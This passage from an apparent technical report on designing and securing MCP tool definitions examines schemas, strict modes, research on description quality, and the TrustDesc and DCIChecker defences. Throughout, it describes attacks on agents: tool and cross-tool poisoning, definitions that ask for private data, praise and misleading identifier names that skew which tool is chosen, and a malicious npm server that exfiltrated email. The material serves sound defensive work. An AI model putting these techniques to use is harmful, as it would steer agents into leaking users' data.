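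- **Fixed lists** (`enum`) allow only the listed values, such as two currencies.
- **Ranges** (`minimum` and `maximum`) exclude negative amounts and set a ceiling.
- **Patterns** (`pattern`) restrict the characters in a piece of text and their order.
- **Refusal of unlisted fields** (`additionalProperties: false`) stops the model from inventing arguments. Without it, a schema accepts any extra field.

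OpenAI's general principle is to make invalid states impossible to represent. Its example is a function `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)`, which allows a call that turns the light on and off at once. Using a single argument that must be either "on" or "off" makes that call impossible, which is a stronger safeguard than asking the model in the description not to set both.

Since July 2026, MCP schemas may use any keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, the standard they are based on, according to the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026). Schemas can therefore include rules that connect fields, such as requiring one field only when another has a certain value.

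These rules only take effect when software checks each call against them. MCP requires servers to validate their inputs, but an application should also validate them before sending any data.

### The payment tool rewritten

In this hypothetical example, a bank runs the server and a small business uses the agent to pay its suppliers. The bank has never seen the invoices, so the model must supply the amount and the invoice number.

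```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "description": "Send one payment from the user's business account to pay one supplier invoice. Use it only when the user asks to pay a specific invoice. Do not use it for refunds, salaries or transfers between the user's own accounts, or to look up past payments. The money leaves at once and this tool cannot recall it. If any argument is missing or unclear, ask the user before calling. A repeated payment of the same invoice to the same account returns already_paid and moves no money.",
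  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee_account": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{2}[A-Z0-9]{11,30}$",
        "description": "Supplier's IBAN, without spaces, from the user's saved supplier list. Never from an email or an invoice."
      },
      "amount_cents": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "maximum": 500000,
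        "description": "Total due on the invoice, in cents. 12050 means 120.50."
      },
      "currency": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["EUR", "USD"],
        "description": "Currency stated on the invoice."
      },
      "invoice_number": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^[A-Z0-9-]{1,20}$",
        "description": "Number printed on the invoice the user asked to pay."
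      }
    },
    "required": ["payee_account", "amount_cents", "currency", "invoice_number"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payment_id": { "type": "string" },
      "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["sent", "already_paid"] }
    },
    "required": ["payment_id", "status"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": {
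    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

An IBAN (international bank account number) consists of a two-letter country code, two check digits and the account number. The old `payment` definition allowed every call in the table below. The last column shows how firmly the new definition excludes each one.

| Wrong call | What changed | How firm is the exclusion? |
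|---|---|---|
| No arguments at all | All four are required | Schema |
| Payee given as "Anna" | Pattern for an IBAN | Schema |
| Amount of 120.5, or −5,000 | Whole number, minimum of 1 | Schema |
| Amount of 50 million cents | Maximum of 500,000 | Schema |
| 120 written for a bill of 120 euros, which would pay 1.20 | Unit in the name, with an example | Wording only |
| Payment in yen, which has no cents | Two listed currencies | Schema |
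| Private text copied into `details` | No free-text field, and no unlisted fields | Schema, except for what fits into 20 characters |
| A call to find out whether a supplier has been paid | Purpose and exclusions in the description | Wording only |
| Paying the same invoice twice | Invoice number, which the bank compares with past payments | The server's code |
| A well-formed payment to an attacker's account | Stated source for the account number | Wording only |

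The schema excludes malformed calls, but it cannot exclude a well-formed call with the wrong values. An amount of 120 is valid in cents even when the intended amount was 120 euros, and the attacker's account has a valid IBAN. If the bank also stores the supplier list, its server should refuse any account that isn't on it, which would turn the last row into a rule enforced by code.

Even that would not stop the agent from paying a genuine supplier for an invoice the user never mentioned. No definition, however precise, can rule this out, because its author writes it before the user asks for anything.

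### Strict modes and their limits

A model can normally deviate from a tool's schema, but OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a **strict mode** that prevents this. A model generates its output in small pieces called tokens. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the company first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next. The model can then generate only tokens that keep the output valid. If the schema requires a whole number of passengers, for example, the model can write `2` but not `"two"`. Strict mode also ensures that the tool's name is one of those provided.

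The developer turns on strict mode in the request to the model, since MCP's tool definition has no field for it. OpenAI then requires the schema to refuse unlisted fields and mark every field as required, so an optional field must accept `null`. If the developer turns strict mode on for a schema that breaks these rules, OpenAI rejects the request. If the developer leaves the setting out, the newer Responses interface tries to convert the schema. If it can't, it goes ahead without strict mode, and the only sign is `strict: false` in the reply. Chat Completions, the older interface, does not use strict mode unless the developer turns it on. It is safer to turn strict mode on explicitly and deal with any error.

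Strict modes enforce only part of what a schema can express. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Anthropic rejects schemas that set a minimum or maximum for a number, so `send_payment` would fail as written, and the developer would have to remove the range and check the amount in code. *Structured outputs* also says that most of Anthropic's programming libraries remove the unsupported limits and copy them into the argument's description, and that some then check the answer against the original schema. A library that skips this check passes the 5,000-euro ceiling to the model but doesn't enforce it.

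Some smaller exceptions can still surprise developers. Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of values from a fixed list, so code should ignore case when comparing them. It accepts at most 20 strict tools in a request and recommends reserving strict mode for tools where a violation would do real harm. Output can also break the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or hits its length limit, and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* has the same two exceptions. *Strict tool use* says developers need not validate calls, which goes too far given these exceptions. A payment tool should still validate every call, since the check adds almost no overhead.

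The larger limitation is that strict mode controls a value's form but not whether it is right, so it can hide a missing value. Suppose the user asks to pay a supplier without giving an invoice number. Once the model begins a call to `send_payment`, it must fill in `invoice_number` and could invent `INV-001`, which fits the pattern. Allowing `null` would let the model avoid inventing a number but would also permit payments without an invoice. For this tool, it is better to keep the field required, instruct the model to ask the user for a missing number before calling the tool, and reject any number that fails argument grounding.

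Strict mode doesn't protect against a poisoned definition either. It enforces whatever schema it receives, so if a malicious supplier adds a required argument for private data, strict mode forces the model to fill it in.

### Security rules for authors

The developers' guides are meant mainly to improve accuracy, but honest authors should also follow some rules for security. These rules are useful partly because attackers will ignore them. If honest definitions never contain certain things, a reviewer or scanner can treat those things as a warning.

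*A description should cover only its own tool.* An honest description rarely needs to mention another tool, so a claim about one may be a sign of cross-tool poisoning. A supplier has no good reason to explain how somebody else's email tool works, for example. The `send_payment` description excludes refunds without naming a refund tool. Tools on the same server that work together are a reasonable exception. MCP's specification describes a shopping server where `create_basket` returns an identifier that `add_item` needs, and an author may explain that connection.

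*A tool definition should instruct the model only about calls to that tool.* It can include "Ask the user if an argument is missing", but not "Always call this tool first" or "use this for anything involving code", because the user and the application's developer should decide how the agent does the rest of its work. Some honest suppliers' tools will be called less often as a result.

*The model should supply only the arguments that the code can't fill in.* OpenAI gives developers this advice to reduce the burden on the model, but it also improves security. If the user has just selected an order from a menu, the refund tool should not ask the model for an order number, because the code can add it. In MCPTox, the most effective attacks changed one argument of an otherwise correct call, and an attacker can't use the model to change an argument that the model never writes. For the same reason,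 a company that stores invoices in its own system should offer a simpler tool than `send_payment`, which takes only an invoice number and looks up the rest.

A tool call may need information that only the user has. MCP lets a server answer the call with a request for it, such as a form for entering a username, so the model doesn't have to guess. A malicious server could also use such a form to request a password, so the application should make clear which server sent the request.

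*Broad tools are split into narrow ones.* The old `payment` tool might send money, issue refunds and look up past transactions, and an application would have to treat all three alike. With a separate `get_payment_status`, the application can let the agent look up transactions freely and require confirmation only when money moves. An agent that only prepares reports does not need access to `send_payment`.

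This last rule conflicts with the developers' advice on accuracy. Anthropic recommends merging related operations because a model with fewer tools is less likely to pick the wrong one. Its example is a single tool that creates, reviews or merges a code change, depending on an `action` argument. OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20 functions and combining those that always run in sequence. This advice has merit, because hundreds of tiny tools would bring back the confusion that precise definitions are supposed to remove.

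The best compromise is to combine operations into one tool only if they carry the same risk. One tool can look up payments by either date or supplier. Reviewing a code change and merging it should be separate tools, because only merging changes the product's code, and one set of annotations cannot describe both. If many tools remain, OpenAI's tool search can load definitions only as the model needs them, which keeps the initial choice small without combining operations that carry different risks.

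## Do clearer definitions make agents safer or only more accurate?

Clearer definitions make agents more accurate, though the gains are modest and uneven, and there is much less evidence that they make agents safer. Researchers have measured a security benefit only where the tool's supplier is honest, and several studies suggest that better wording would help a dishonest supplier just as much.

### How bad are existing descriptions?

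The researchers behind *From Docs to Descriptions* had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compare tool descriptions from 10,831 MCP servers with the tools' code and group the problems it found. They then matched the groups to established criteria for software documentation, which gave 18 kinds of defect in four dimensions:

| Dimension | What a good description does | Kinds of defect | Most common defects (cases) |
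|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Matches the code | 6 | Wrong meaning for an argument (3,449), unclear limits (1,137) |
| Functionality | Explains what the tool is for and when to call it | 4 | Repeated tool name (7,894), confusing account of the function (3,572) |
| Completeness | Covers arguments, results and side effects | 4 | Nothing on results (3,093), nothing on arguments (1,285) |
| Conciseness | Leaves out padding and jargon | 4 | Irrelevant detail (2,904), too many technical terms (467) |

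Most of these defects make a tool hard to choose or use correctly. The defects that matter most for security are rarer. The model found 931 cases of undeclared behaviour and 773 of missing side effects, though a stronger model might produce different counts.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard. ("Smell" is programmers' slang for a sign of poor quality.) Three models rated 856 tools from 103 servers on a scale of 1 to 5 for each of six criteria: purpose, usage guidelines, limitations, arguments, completeness and examples. An average below 3 on any criterion counted as a defect, and 97.1% of the tools had at least one. The purpose was unclear in 56% of descriptions, and 89.8% did not adequately state the tool's limitations. The entire description of PayPal's official tool for creating invoices was "Creates PayPal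 Invoice Link." Servers maintained by companies scored no better than those maintained by volunteers.

A poorly written tool description can still match what the code does. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model to compare the definitions of 19,200 tools with their code and found a mismatch in 9.9% of them. The mismatched tools came from 35% of the 2,214 servers. The most common mismatch, at 35.4%, was a description that overstated what the code could do, and 24.8% were undeclared side effects.

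One tool was clearly described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. Rewording the description for clarity would have left the error in place, because correcting it required comparing the description with the code.

### Good descriptions attract calls

*From Docs to Descriptions* also tested how wording affects a model's choice of tool. For each of ten kinds of server, gpt-4o-mini had to choose between tools that ran identical code but had different descriptions. The test used 100 requests for each kind, from a bare "Read file" to requests that gave the exact path and the reason. Every request started a new session, and each tool had a random identifier so that its name could not influence the choice.

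Functionality affected tool selection most. The model chose a tool 17.8% of the time when its description was good on functionality and 6.2% when it was poor. The rates were 15.9% and 7.1% for accuracy, 14.3% and 8.4% for completeness, and 10.6% and 9.1% for conciseness. Functionality had its largest effect on the shortest requests, which gave the model little other information.

The model never saw the code, so it could not check whether a description was true. The accuracy result must therefore come from something in the text, such as more exact explanations of the arguments. A false description written just as exactly might have done equally well, but the researchers didn't test one.

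Their other experiment used ten groups of five real servers, and the servers in each group did the same job. In each group, they rewrote one server's description to meet all four standards and left the other four unchanged. Over 1,000 requests, the model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, ranging from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

The 20% baseline is what each of five equally attractive servers would get by chance. The researchers did not report how often the model had chosen the same servers before the rewrite, so the true gain may be larger or smaller than 52 points. The result shows that wording can strongly influence which of several equivalent tools a model picks, at least for one small model. It doesn't show that the model made better choices, since all five servers in a group could do the job.

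### Effects on task success

Hasan and colleagues tested whether better descriptions help agents complete tasks. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite the descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 231 tasks and 202 tools, and ran the tools to collect realistic examples and limitations. They then used automated checks to determine whether an agent had completed each task.

| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, rewritten |
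|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. The benchmark has six subject areas, which makes 24 combinations of model and area. Success rose in 13 of them and fell in four. The largest fall was for GLM-4.5 on web searches, from 27.3% to 18.2%.

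For three of the four models, the original figures come from the benchmark's creators, because rerunning them would have cost too much. The researchers also had to use a different search server, which may explain the two drops in web search performance. Qwen3-Next is the only model they ran with both sets of descriptions, so its gain of 5.6 points is the most reliable. It also needed fewer steps, which casts some doubt on the headline increase in steps. However, its context window was too small for the full descriptions, so it received a shorter version without the examples and argument explanations.

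Shorter descriptions sometimes worked better. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 67.5% of financial tasks when the descriptions gave only each tool's purpose and usage guidelines, compared with 57.5% with the full rewrite. The researchers suspect that the limitations section caused the drop, because the rewriting model had left a vague remark there about a contradiction in the stock-price tool. Leaving out the examples made no significant difference in the five combinations they tested, so a missing example is a weak reason to call a description defective.

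### Dishonest suppliers can write clearly too

A malicious supplier can easily write a tool definition that passes OpenAI's intern test. For example, the supplier of a weather tool could require the user's home address, explain that this allows a street-level forecast, and pass the address on to an advertiser. An intern would know exactly when to call the tool and what to enter. The definition is unambiguous, but it doesn't disclose that an advertiser receives the address, which would make the user refuse.

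Quality scores would not expose this supplier. The three models in Hasan and colleagues' study scored the text without seeing the code, so a false description could get full marks. The researchers suggest that registries of MCP servers display quality badges based on such scores. Badges could help developers find usable tools, but would be dangerous if anyone took them as a sign that a tool is safe. An attacker can also easily improve a description's wording with GPT-4.1-mini, which raised the median scores in the study from between 1 and 2 to nearly 5.

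A supplier may be able to get its tool chosen more often without making the description more informative. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025) found that some edits to a description can greatly increase how often models use a tool. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) separated praise from information by giving two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, pairs of matched listings. Several kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini, and a checkable specification did no better than a single superlative.

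Praise also led the models to choose tools that could not do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. But neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had. A plainly stated limit can therefore protect an agent from exaggeration if the supplier is honest about it and the model can easily compare it with the request.

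*BiasBusters* (2025) found, by contrast, that promotional wording had little consistent influence on which tool a model chose. The best predictor was how closely a tool's description resembled the request in meaning. The results may differ because *BiasBusters* looked for features that predict selection, while Wang added praise to one of two matched listings. Either result is useful to a dishonest supplier, who can describe exactly the task users are likely to request and so receive the data passed in more calls.

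Improving the definitions of honest tools might reduce the attacker's advantage. The rewritten servers in *From Docs to Descriptions* competed with four whose descriptions were unimproved, and would presumably have won less often against equally good ones. Wang found that the format helps too. When listings praised tools in ordinary prose, nano chose the capable tool 49% of the time, compared with 88% when they gave limits in structured fields without sales text. But suppliers can also lie in structured fields, so the registry would have to verify the values, which Wang did not test.

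### The security effects that researchers have measured

The clearest measured benefit is for non-malicious tools with vulnerable code. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied tools that pass outside input into a sensitive operation without checking it properly. For instance, a tool that converts web pages to text might also fetch private pages from the company's network if given their addresses. Only 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions they collected contained any security guidance.

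The SPELLSMITH system estimates a tool's risks from its definition, then adds a warning to the description with advice on which calls to refuse. Tests on GPT-4o used 792 malicious prompts and also tried a generic warning and a warning about the wrong vulnerability. Each test was repeated with an extra step in which the model reconsiders a call before it runs.

| Security text in the description | Attack success rate | With reconsideration |
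|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| Generic warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong vulnerability | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the identified risk | 6.69% | 0.04% |

The warnings clearly made GPT-4o harder to exploit, but their accuracy mattered little. A warning about the wrong vulnerability produced over nine-tenths of the reduction, so the model seems to have become more cautious in general. That is useful when the supplier is honest. But the model also acted on incorrect security advice, which a malicious supplier could try to exploit with false reassurance. The benchmark contained only attacks, so the results don't show how many legitimate calls the warnings would block.

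These results do not apply to tool poisoning, because Shi, Fu and colleagues assume the supplier and server are trustworthy and the attack comes through the user's input. Reconsidering each call also helped more than any warning alone, which favours checking calls over relying on descriptions.

The other security benefits of clear definitions are inferences, some better supported than others.

Clearer definitions probably reduce harmful mistakes, because an agent that understands its tools should make fewer mistakes like the one in Ye and colleagues' Excel example. But Hasan and colleagues did not measure this effect. They measured completed tasks, so a task that merely fails counts the same as one in which the agent deletes the wrong file. They also did not measure whether the additional steps that three of their models took create new risks, which they could, since each result an agent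 reads may contain planted instructions.

A precise definition of a legitimate tool might help a model reject false rules about that tool in a poisoned description of another tool, because the definition would contradict them. But the model might still follow whichever text is worded more forcefully. Researchers could test this by running the same attacks against vague and precise definitions of the legitimate tools, but neither MCPTox nor Shaikh and Montaruli's study includes that comparison.

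The inference that clearer definitions allow better checks on calls has the firmest basis, because software can compare a call only with limits and sources that someone has specified. How many attacks these checks stop depends on who controls the definition. A malicious supplier can define a weather tool to require the user's home address, and a call that sends the address then matches the definition. The check must therefore also compare the call with what the user asked for.

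## Can a description be generated from the tool's own code?

A description can be generated from a tool's code, at least when the source is available. TrustDesc, which Ye and colleagues published in April 2026, discards the supplier's description and has a language model write a new one from the code, so anything an attacker wrote in the original description never reaches the agent. In their tests, an agent completed slightly more tasks with the new descriptions than with the originals, and each cost as little as 1.3 cents to produce.

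The supplier still writes the code, however, so if the weather tool from the previous section requires a home address, the generated schema will too. The generated description might at least mention that the tool passes the address to an advertiser, which the supplier would have left out.

### Finding the code that a tool can reach

The tools on an MCP server usually share code. One file server in the tests offers 14 tools. Giving a model the whole codebase would be expensive, and the model could easily attribute one tool's features to another. TrustDesc's first stage, SliceMin, therefore extracts the code for a single tool.

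SliceMin first finds the tool's entry function, the code the server runs first when an agent calls the tool. Developers usually link a tool's name to its entry function in one of three ways, and searching for these patterns found the function for 46 of the 52 tools tested. SliceMin uses a language model to find the rest. Ordinary program analysis then follows calls from the entry function through every function they lead to, mapping everything the tool might run. The analysis records calls to outside libraries but doesn't examine the libraries' code.

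This map usually includes too much. Here is a simplified version of one of the researchers' examples, a tool that searches the arXiv database of research papers:

```python
def search_arxiv(query, max_results):
    return search_handler(arxiv_searcher, query, max_results)

def search_handler(searcher, query, max_results, **kwargs):
    if "year" in kwargs:
        return searcher.search(query, max_results, year=kwargs["year"])
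    return searcher.search(query, max_results)
```

The second function can filter papers by year, but only if its caller supplies a year. `search_arxiv` never does, so an agent using this tool can't reach the filter. A model that summarised both functions might still write that the tool searches by year. To prevent this, SliceMin shows a language model one function at a time, together with the places that call it, and the model deletes any code the tool can't reach.

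Trimming unused code can matter even for strong models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the untrimmed code of a tool for Excel charts and wrongly reported that users could customise the chart's style. Given the trimmed code, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b described the tool correctly. But a model that trims code can delete something the tool uses, and that code would then be missing from the later stages. The tests measured only finished descriptions, so they don't show how often this happens.

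### Writing the new description

In the second stage, called DescGen, a model reads the trimmed code and writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema. An attacker who expects this could put persuasive text in the code, so DescGen first removes all comments and docstrings. Docstrings are explanatory notes inside Python functions, and many MCP servers send them out as their tool descriptions.

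The names of functions and variables are harder to deal with, because they help the model understand the code. DescGen shortens each one to 20 characters, which is long enough for most legitimate names but too short for an advertisement. A second model then removes promotional words such as "best" from what remains.

These steps leave some openings because they don't cover error messages and other text that the program needs when it runs. Ye and colleagues assume that a separate filter will catch outright instructions hidden in code. DescGen also doesn't rename the tool, so the agent still sees the name the supplier chose.

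### Running test tasks to delete false claims

A model can misread even the right code. The Excel tool `apply_formula` rejects any formula that doesn't begin with an equals sign, but the code for this rule is two calls below the entry function. In its first draft, the model wrote that the tool adds a missing equals sign. An agent that believed this might leave out the sign, and the tool would reject its formulas.

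The third stage, DynVer, caught the mistake. It picks out the statements in a draft that can be tested by running the tool, and has a model turn each into a task. Here, the task was for an agent to write a formula without the equals sign. The tool returned an error, and another model judged from the log that the statement was false. DynVer deleted the statement and changed the argument's description to say that the equals sign is required.

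DynVer tests only the claims in the draft, so it removes false claims but doesn't detect omissions. Suppose a file-search tool also uploads each query to an outside server. If the draft omits the upload, DynVer has nothing to test. If the draft includes it, DynVer could still delete this true warning, because it discards statements that it cannot check by running the tool, and the upload might leave no trace in the tool's results.

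The test tasks also use the real tool. Before running them on something like `send_payment`, the operator would need a test account.

### Accuracy and cost

Ye and colleagues randomly chose 20 MCP servers written in Python or TypeScript and dropped eight that ran remotely or needed a paid account. The remaining 12 provided 52 tools. A language model wrote four tasks for each tool, 208 in total, and an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash attempted every task with each set of descriptions. The researchers read the logs to decide whether each attempt had succeeded.

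| Model that wrote the descriptions | Tasks completed | Cost per tool | Time per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original descriptions) | 84.1% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.9% | $0.106 | 52.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | $0.013 | 25.7 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1% | $0.067 | 97.3 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.5% | No fee (own hardware) | 36.3 s |

With the generated descriptions, the average was 182.5 completed tasks (87.7%), compared with 175 with the originals, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. The paper reports this gain as 4.3%, the relative increase in completed tasks.

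The true gain may be smaller. The researchers derived half of the tasks from the generated descriptions, so some tasks may depend on features that the original descriptions never mentioned. The paper doesn't report results for the other half alone, which would have been a fairer comparison. For security, it's enough that the agent did no worse, because an application can then throw away the supplier's text without losing utility.

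Cost is not a serious obstacle either. An application needs to generate a description only once for each version of a tool, and DynVer accounts for about 70% of both the time and the money this takes. With the generated descriptions, tasks cost 0.3% more on average and finished 1.7% faster, probably because the agent made fewer failed calls.

The generated descriptions were compared with mostly poor originals. Ye and colleagues judged only 16 of the 52 originals complete and detailed, and only nine gave an example of use. Descriptions in larger samples are no better. Shi, Fu and colleagues, who built SPELLSMITH, found that 65% of 1,856 descriptions stated only the tool's basic function. Shi, Zhang and colleagues found no description at all for 2,170 of the 19,200 tools they extracted. They suspect that some developers leave out the docstring because they don't know that MCP's Python kit uses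 it as the description.

An incomplete description can also lead an agent to bypass a tool's safeguards. `apply_formula` blocks certain unsafe formulas, such as those that use Excel's HYPERLINK function, but its original description didn't mention this. When a task required one of these formulas, the agent tried `apply_formula`, got an error, and wrote the same formula with the general data-writing tool, which has no such check. The generated description listed the restriction, so the agent could reject the task before calling any tool.

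### Evidence against known attacks

TrustDesc neutralised all seven publicly available poisoned tools that Ye and colleagues collected, five of which they classified as explicit poisoning and two as implicit. For each tool, they identified the instructions or exaggerated words in the original description and checked that nothing similar appeared in the new one. They didn't run the attacks against an agent.

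Seven tools is a small sample. If TrustDesc failed on a third of all poisoned tools, it would still get all seven right about 6% of the time. Success was also likely by design, because the attackers wrote these descriptions for agents that read the supplier's text, which TrustDesc doesn't use. The result confirms that the system works as intended, but an attacker who knows about it would target the tool's code instead.

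The researchers also tested whether the new descriptions help an agent choose the better of two tools. They made worse copies of 12 tools, generated descriptions for all the originals and copies, and had the agent choose between an original and one of its copies. The agent chose the copy 18.8% of the time when one feature was disabled and about 14% of the time when two were. But it chose copies without security checks 41.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. The descriptions evidently convey a tool's capabilities better than how safely it works.

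### Evidence against an attacker who adapts

To test TrustDesc against an attacker who targets the code, Ye and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rename functions and variables in the same 12 tools, using flattering words. TrustDesc generated a description for each renamed tool and for its original, and the agent chose between the two. Gemini then received the result and renamed them again, for 15 rounds. The agent chose the renamed tools between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time.

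The researchers found no upward trend over the rounds (p = 0.87 in one test and 0.92 in another) and concluded that renaming alone cannot reliably influence the agent. The tests don't support that conclusion, because they show only that the attacker didn't keep improving. If flattering names had raised the share to 60% in the first round and it had stayed there, the attack would have worked from the start without producing any upward trend.

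The paper doesn't report the average share or test whether it differs from 50%, so it doesn't establish whether the names had any effect. The range weakly suggests that they did, because the highest round was 17.4 points above 50% and the lowest only 5.3 below, which is more lopsided than one would expect from chance. But each round was small. If the rounds used the four tasks per tool from the accuracy test, each had at most 48 choices, and chance alone would often move the result by seven points and occasionally by 14. Chance is also likely to have raised the highest of the 15 results.

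The results are therefore consistent with either no effect or an advantage of several points. Even without a trend, an attacker can publish the version that did best. A new trial of that version against an unchanged copy would show how much of its lead was luck.

The attacking model also used only flattery and didn't try names that misstate what the code does. There is good evidence that such names can mislead models. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in a piece of code with names from unrelated code, without changing what it did. The models' answers often shifted towards the meaning the false names suggested, and neither special prompts nor further training removed the problem. The models were old, with GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 among the strongest, but *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans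 Do?* (2026) also found that models that reason step by step were confidently wrong more often when names were misleading.

Newer models may cope better if the code is readable. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 corrected wrong names in every test on readable code. When he disguised the code, the model kept wrong names in all 13 ordinary attempts to reconstruct it, and explicit warnings to check the names made no difference. The study covered only two programs, and in 15 of 17 reconstructions of one of them, the model described the operation correctly in a comment beside the wrong name. TrustDesc needs a correct description rather than correct names, so it might do better than these results suggest. It would still be sensible to reject any tool whose code is deliberately hard to read.

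DynVer offers some further protection. If a false name leads the model to write that a tool deletes files when it only lists them, a test task will expose the error, but a claim that the tool is "efficient" is much harder to refute this way.

### Comparing the description with the code instead

An alternative is to keep the supplier's description and check it against the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues' DCIChecker, which found mismatches in 9.9% of tools, first collects the tool's code, including functions up to three calls deep. It then asks a model whether the description and code are consistent and, in a separate prompt, whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it uses a third prompt to compare the two explanations and reach a decision.

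Asking both questions is worth the extra step. On 400 pairs the researchers checked by hand, the first prompt alone found 47% of the mismatches. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The full procedure found 97%, with 4% false alarms.

That 97% is probably higher than DCIChecker would achieve in ordinary use. Half of the 400 pairs were ones it had flagged, although it flags only about one pair in nine. It missed a mismatch in five of the 200 pairs it had passed. If it missed mismatches at the same rate in all the pairs it passed in the full study, it found roughly 83% of the mismatches.

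Some of the mismatches it did find matter for security. According to its description, one tool would ask for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order immediately. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

An earlier checker, MCPDiFF, compares a server's documentation with its code. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, ran it on 10,240 servers and found substantial mismatches in about 13%. Their example is a tool that looks up a user's profile and also changes the record of when that user was last active. MCPDiFF looks for undocumented behaviour and ignores documented features that the code lacks. Such missing features are the most common mismatch in Shi, Zhang and colleagues' study, so the two studies' figures measure different things.

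Comparing a description with its tool's code has an advantage over replacing the description, because a large mismatch warns the user about the supplier. TrustDesc replaces the description and so discards that evidence. But a description can accurately describe its own tool and also contain an instruction about somebody else's email tool. Replacement removes that instruction even if nobody notices it. Both methods read the same code, so an application could run both, giving the agent the generated description and showing the user any serious disagreement with the original.

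### What has to be true of the source code

TrustDesc assumes that the source code is available, that it matches the program that runs, and that it is not itself malicious.

The first assumption fails for servers that run on the supplier's computers, where nobody else can inspect the code. Ye and colleagues exclude such servers from their claims. Tools on these servers keep their original descriptions, and through cross-tool poisoning, even one of those descriptions can affect how the agent uses tools whose descriptions were generated from code.

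The second assumption is hard to check. Developers usually publish code on GitHub or a similar site, but users install a finished package from a registry, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript and TypeScript. The developer builds that package, and the registry doesn't check that it matches the published code. An outsider can try to rebuild the package from that code and compare the two. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (*Reproducibility is Not Enough*, 2026) did this automatically for 34,005 packages in four registries. Among packages without a signed record of their origin, they could rebuild and match only about 27% on npm and 32% on PyPI.

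Most mismatches between a rebuilt package and the published one probably do not come from tampering. Common causes were missing records of which source version the developer used and small differences between build tools. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) rebuilt popular Python packages with two tools, and only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilt packages were byte-for-byte identical to the published ones. Where the source files matched, however, they could show that 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilt packages were equivalent to the published ones. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering, but the user still cannot rule tampering out.

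A simpler solution is to generate the description from the installed package. This should work well for Python, whose packages usually contain readable source. Packages for TypeScript servers often contain minified JavaScript with most of the meaningful names removed, which would make the code harder for the model to describe. Alternatively, the user can build the server from the same source that TrustDesc read.

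A generated description must also continue to match the tool's code after the code changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that the registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions. An application that relies on generated descriptions must therefore detect code changes itself and regenerate them.

The assumptions can fail together, as they did with the npm package `postmark-mcp`. According to The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025), a developer uploaded it on 15 September 2025 as a copy of an official library of the same name for sending email. Two days later, he released version 1.0.16, which secretly sent him copies of users' emails. If TrustDesc had read the official code on GitHub, it would have produced a clean description of a program that the user wasn't running. If it had read the npm package on 15 September, its description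 would have been out of date two days later.

Reading the code of version 1.0.16 might have exposed the copying, but Ye and colleagues don't claim that TrustDesc can do this. They leave malicious code to antivirus programs and code scanners, partly because they found that attackers rarely put it in tools. That may no longer be true. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, from public repositories. Skills differ from MCP tools, and most of these came from a few large campaigns, but attackers do use this route. An attacker can also hide harmful behaviour in an outside library, which SliceMin doesn't open.

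A complete and truthful description doesn't make a call acceptable, since a malicious tool can be described honestly. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out that whether a description matches the code is a separate matter from authorisation. A description may correctly state that a tool uploads local files without saying which folders it may read. A photo backup tool should be able to read the picture folder but not the folder with the user's login keys, and that description covers both.

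## What can be checked when a tool is registered or changed?

An application that can't read a tool's code still receives the tool's definition and can examine it before the model does. It can run these **registration checks** when a user adds a tool and whenever the definition changes. Some checks look for signs of malice in the text, while others only establish whether the definition has changed or who signed it. Software can do the second kind almost perfectly, but a malicious definition can also be unchanged and correctly signed.

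### The form of the definition

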